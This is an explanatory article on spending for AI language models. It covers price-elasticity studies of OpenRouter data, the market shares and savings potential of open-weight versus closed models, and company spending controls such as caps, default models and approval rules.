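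The same task can cost up to 30 times more on one run than on another, Hämäläinen said, so a finance department needs averages over many runs. The other partner, Tanguy Catlin, said companies should know which teams, agents and models account for their spending. He also recommended better sourcing, including cancelling unused licences, negotiating terms and avoiding dependence on one supplier. But he warned against cutting costs indiscriminately, because some of the spending may bring high returns.

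### How much buyers respond to price

Economists measure how use responds to price as an elasticity, the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price. If the elasticity is one, a small price cut leaves total spending about the same.

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter data from January to April 2025, around the release of three models. Developers adopted each model within weeks, but this did not always reduce the use of competing models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced its own predecessor, while the growth of the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash caused no obvious fall in the use of comparable models. Demand was also higher for Sonnet than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Sonnet cost more ($3 per million tokens against $1.25) and scored lower on a coding test (60.4% against 72.9%). This comparison somewhat understates demand for Gemini, since developers could at first use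 it only within tight limits. Fradkin left the price elasticity of demand as an open question because measuring it requires price changes within a single model.

Demirer and colleagues, including Fradkin, later studied how use responds to day-to-day changes in the prices that different hosts charge for the same open-weight model. When a host cut its price by 10%, use of the model there rose by slightly more than 10%. Some of that increase presumably came from other hosts of the same model, so a price cut across the whole market would probably raise total use by less. In the short run, then, lower prices alone don't explain why bills rose.

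*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, gives a much lower estimate. It found that a model with a 10% lower price had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But this figure comes from comparing different models, and the more expensive ones are usually better. Their quality attracts users, which hides some of the effect of price. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a supplier cut the price of one model.

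Buyers spend different amounts on different kinds of work. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimisation, and used the highest-scoring models for programming. Individual firms were less selective. On Microsoft's cloud service, more than half used only one model in any given month, and most of the others gave one model over 90% of their work.

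### Cheap open-weight models that few buyers used

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models accounted for an average of 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and over 95% of the revenue. Closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average but scored only about 10% higher, and open models usually caught up within three to six months.

Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that an open model beat on both price and benchmark scores. If users of these closed models had switched, average prices would have fallen by over 70%. Extending this to the whole market, they estimated savings of $24.8 billion in 2025, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion depending on the method. However, OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, and its customers may not be typical.

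Demirer and colleagues also found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with the same score. They estimated that open models' share of tokens was somewhat higher, at about 25% in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December.

The open-weight share seems to have risen sharply since. Tunguz (2026), an investor who follows OpenRouter's figures, reports that open-weight models had 69.1% of the token volume for named models in one week of mid-2026. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, open-weight models would account for only about 27% of spending.

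### Overpaying or buying something else

Nagle and Yue can't tell from their data why buyers stayed with closed models. Their $24.8 billion figure is best understood as the value of everything that prices and benchmarks leave out, including habit, trust and the trouble of switching.

Small differences in reliability could explain a lot of it. Suppose a company pays 10 cents per task for a closed model, and an open model with the same score costs 84% less. Switching would save 8.4 cents per task, or $84 per 1,000 tasks. If the open model made one more uncaught mistake per 1,000 tasks, the saving would disappear if that mistake cost $84 or more. A test with a few hundred tasks couldn't detect such a difference.

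Switching also has a fixed cost, since staff have to rewrite instructions, test the new model and review its security. If this work costs $50,000, the company in the example recovers it in about six months. A company with a tenth of the bill would need about five years, by which time both models would be long out of date. The smaller company may therefore be sensible to ignore a price difference that the larger one should act on.

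Data protection doesn't clearly favour closed models. A company can run an open-weight model on its own hardware or choose a host it trusts, so using a Chinese model doesn't require sending data to China. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that customers of the leading closed models give up their data as well as paying for tokens, though he was promoting Microsoft's alternative. Legal risk can still rule out a low-priced model, for example if a law firm's clients forbid Chinese models.

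The supplier of a closed model may also end a customer's access. Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding tool, while developing its own coding tool, and OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor after SpaceX bought the company. A developer can't withdraw open-weight files that customers have already downloaded, although a host can stop serving them.

Overpaying is still part of the explanation. Routine emails don't require Opus, even for a company concerned about reliability, and Uber found a better and cheaper model for code review when it tested alternatives. The growth of open-weight use in 2026 also suggests that many buyers weren't firmly committed to closed models, though open models had also improved by then. A typical company could probably save money, but much less than 70%.

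### Spending controls and how they fail

Caps are the simplest control, and Atlassian now gives its engineers AI budgets too. But a cap can cost more in staff time than it saves in fees. If a programmer reaches a $1,500 limit after three weeks, the cap saves about $500 in the fourth. If the programmer loses two hours a day that week, at $100 an hour, the lost time costs $1,000. Separate caps for each tool also encourage people to switch to whichever tool has money left, even if it is worse for the job. Medisetty describes a single allowance across Uber's interactive tools, with alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of expected spending.

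A company can also set a budget for each task and stop the agent when the money runs out. This limits the cost, but it may stop the agent just before it succeeds. In Moon's test, a 10-cent limit would have stopped the 39-cent attempt that solved the competition problem, leaving only cheaper attempts that gave wrong answers.

Default models affect more of the bill because many people never change them. Uber sets reasoning effort to medium and gives well-defined subtasks to a cheaper model, but engineers can override these defaults. A weak default can waste engineers' time. Suppose it saves $2 per session but makes one session in ten take 20 minutes longer. At $100 an hour, the lost time costs an average of $3.33 per session. Staff should therefore be able to change the default easily, and frequent overrides are a sign that it is too weak.

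Requiring approval for expensive models makes people consider whether they need them, but it also takes time. If a request takes ten minutes of staff and management time at $100 an hour, it costs about $17, so requiring approval for a $5 task makes no sense. Managers may also start approving everything without looking. Uber asks for a manager's approval when someone needs a higher spending tier, so managers don't have to decide on each task.

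Targets can distort behaviour whether they reward high use or low cost. Mozilla's technology chief compared tokenmaxxing to the old practice of judging programmers by how many lines of code they wrote. A target for cost per software change could have a similar effect, because staff can meet it by splitting their work into smaller changes. For this reason, Uber tracks cost alongside measures of quality, such as how often engineers undo changes.

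Regular retesting keeps a default model from becoming outdated, and Uber says the best choice for a task can change every few weeks. But frequent testing will sometimes make a pointless switch look worthwhile. If a company compares ten new models with its current one, and all eleven are equally good, there is roughly a 20% chance that at least one new model will look better at the usual 5% significance threshold. Retesting the winner on new tasks before switching would catch most of these false alarms.
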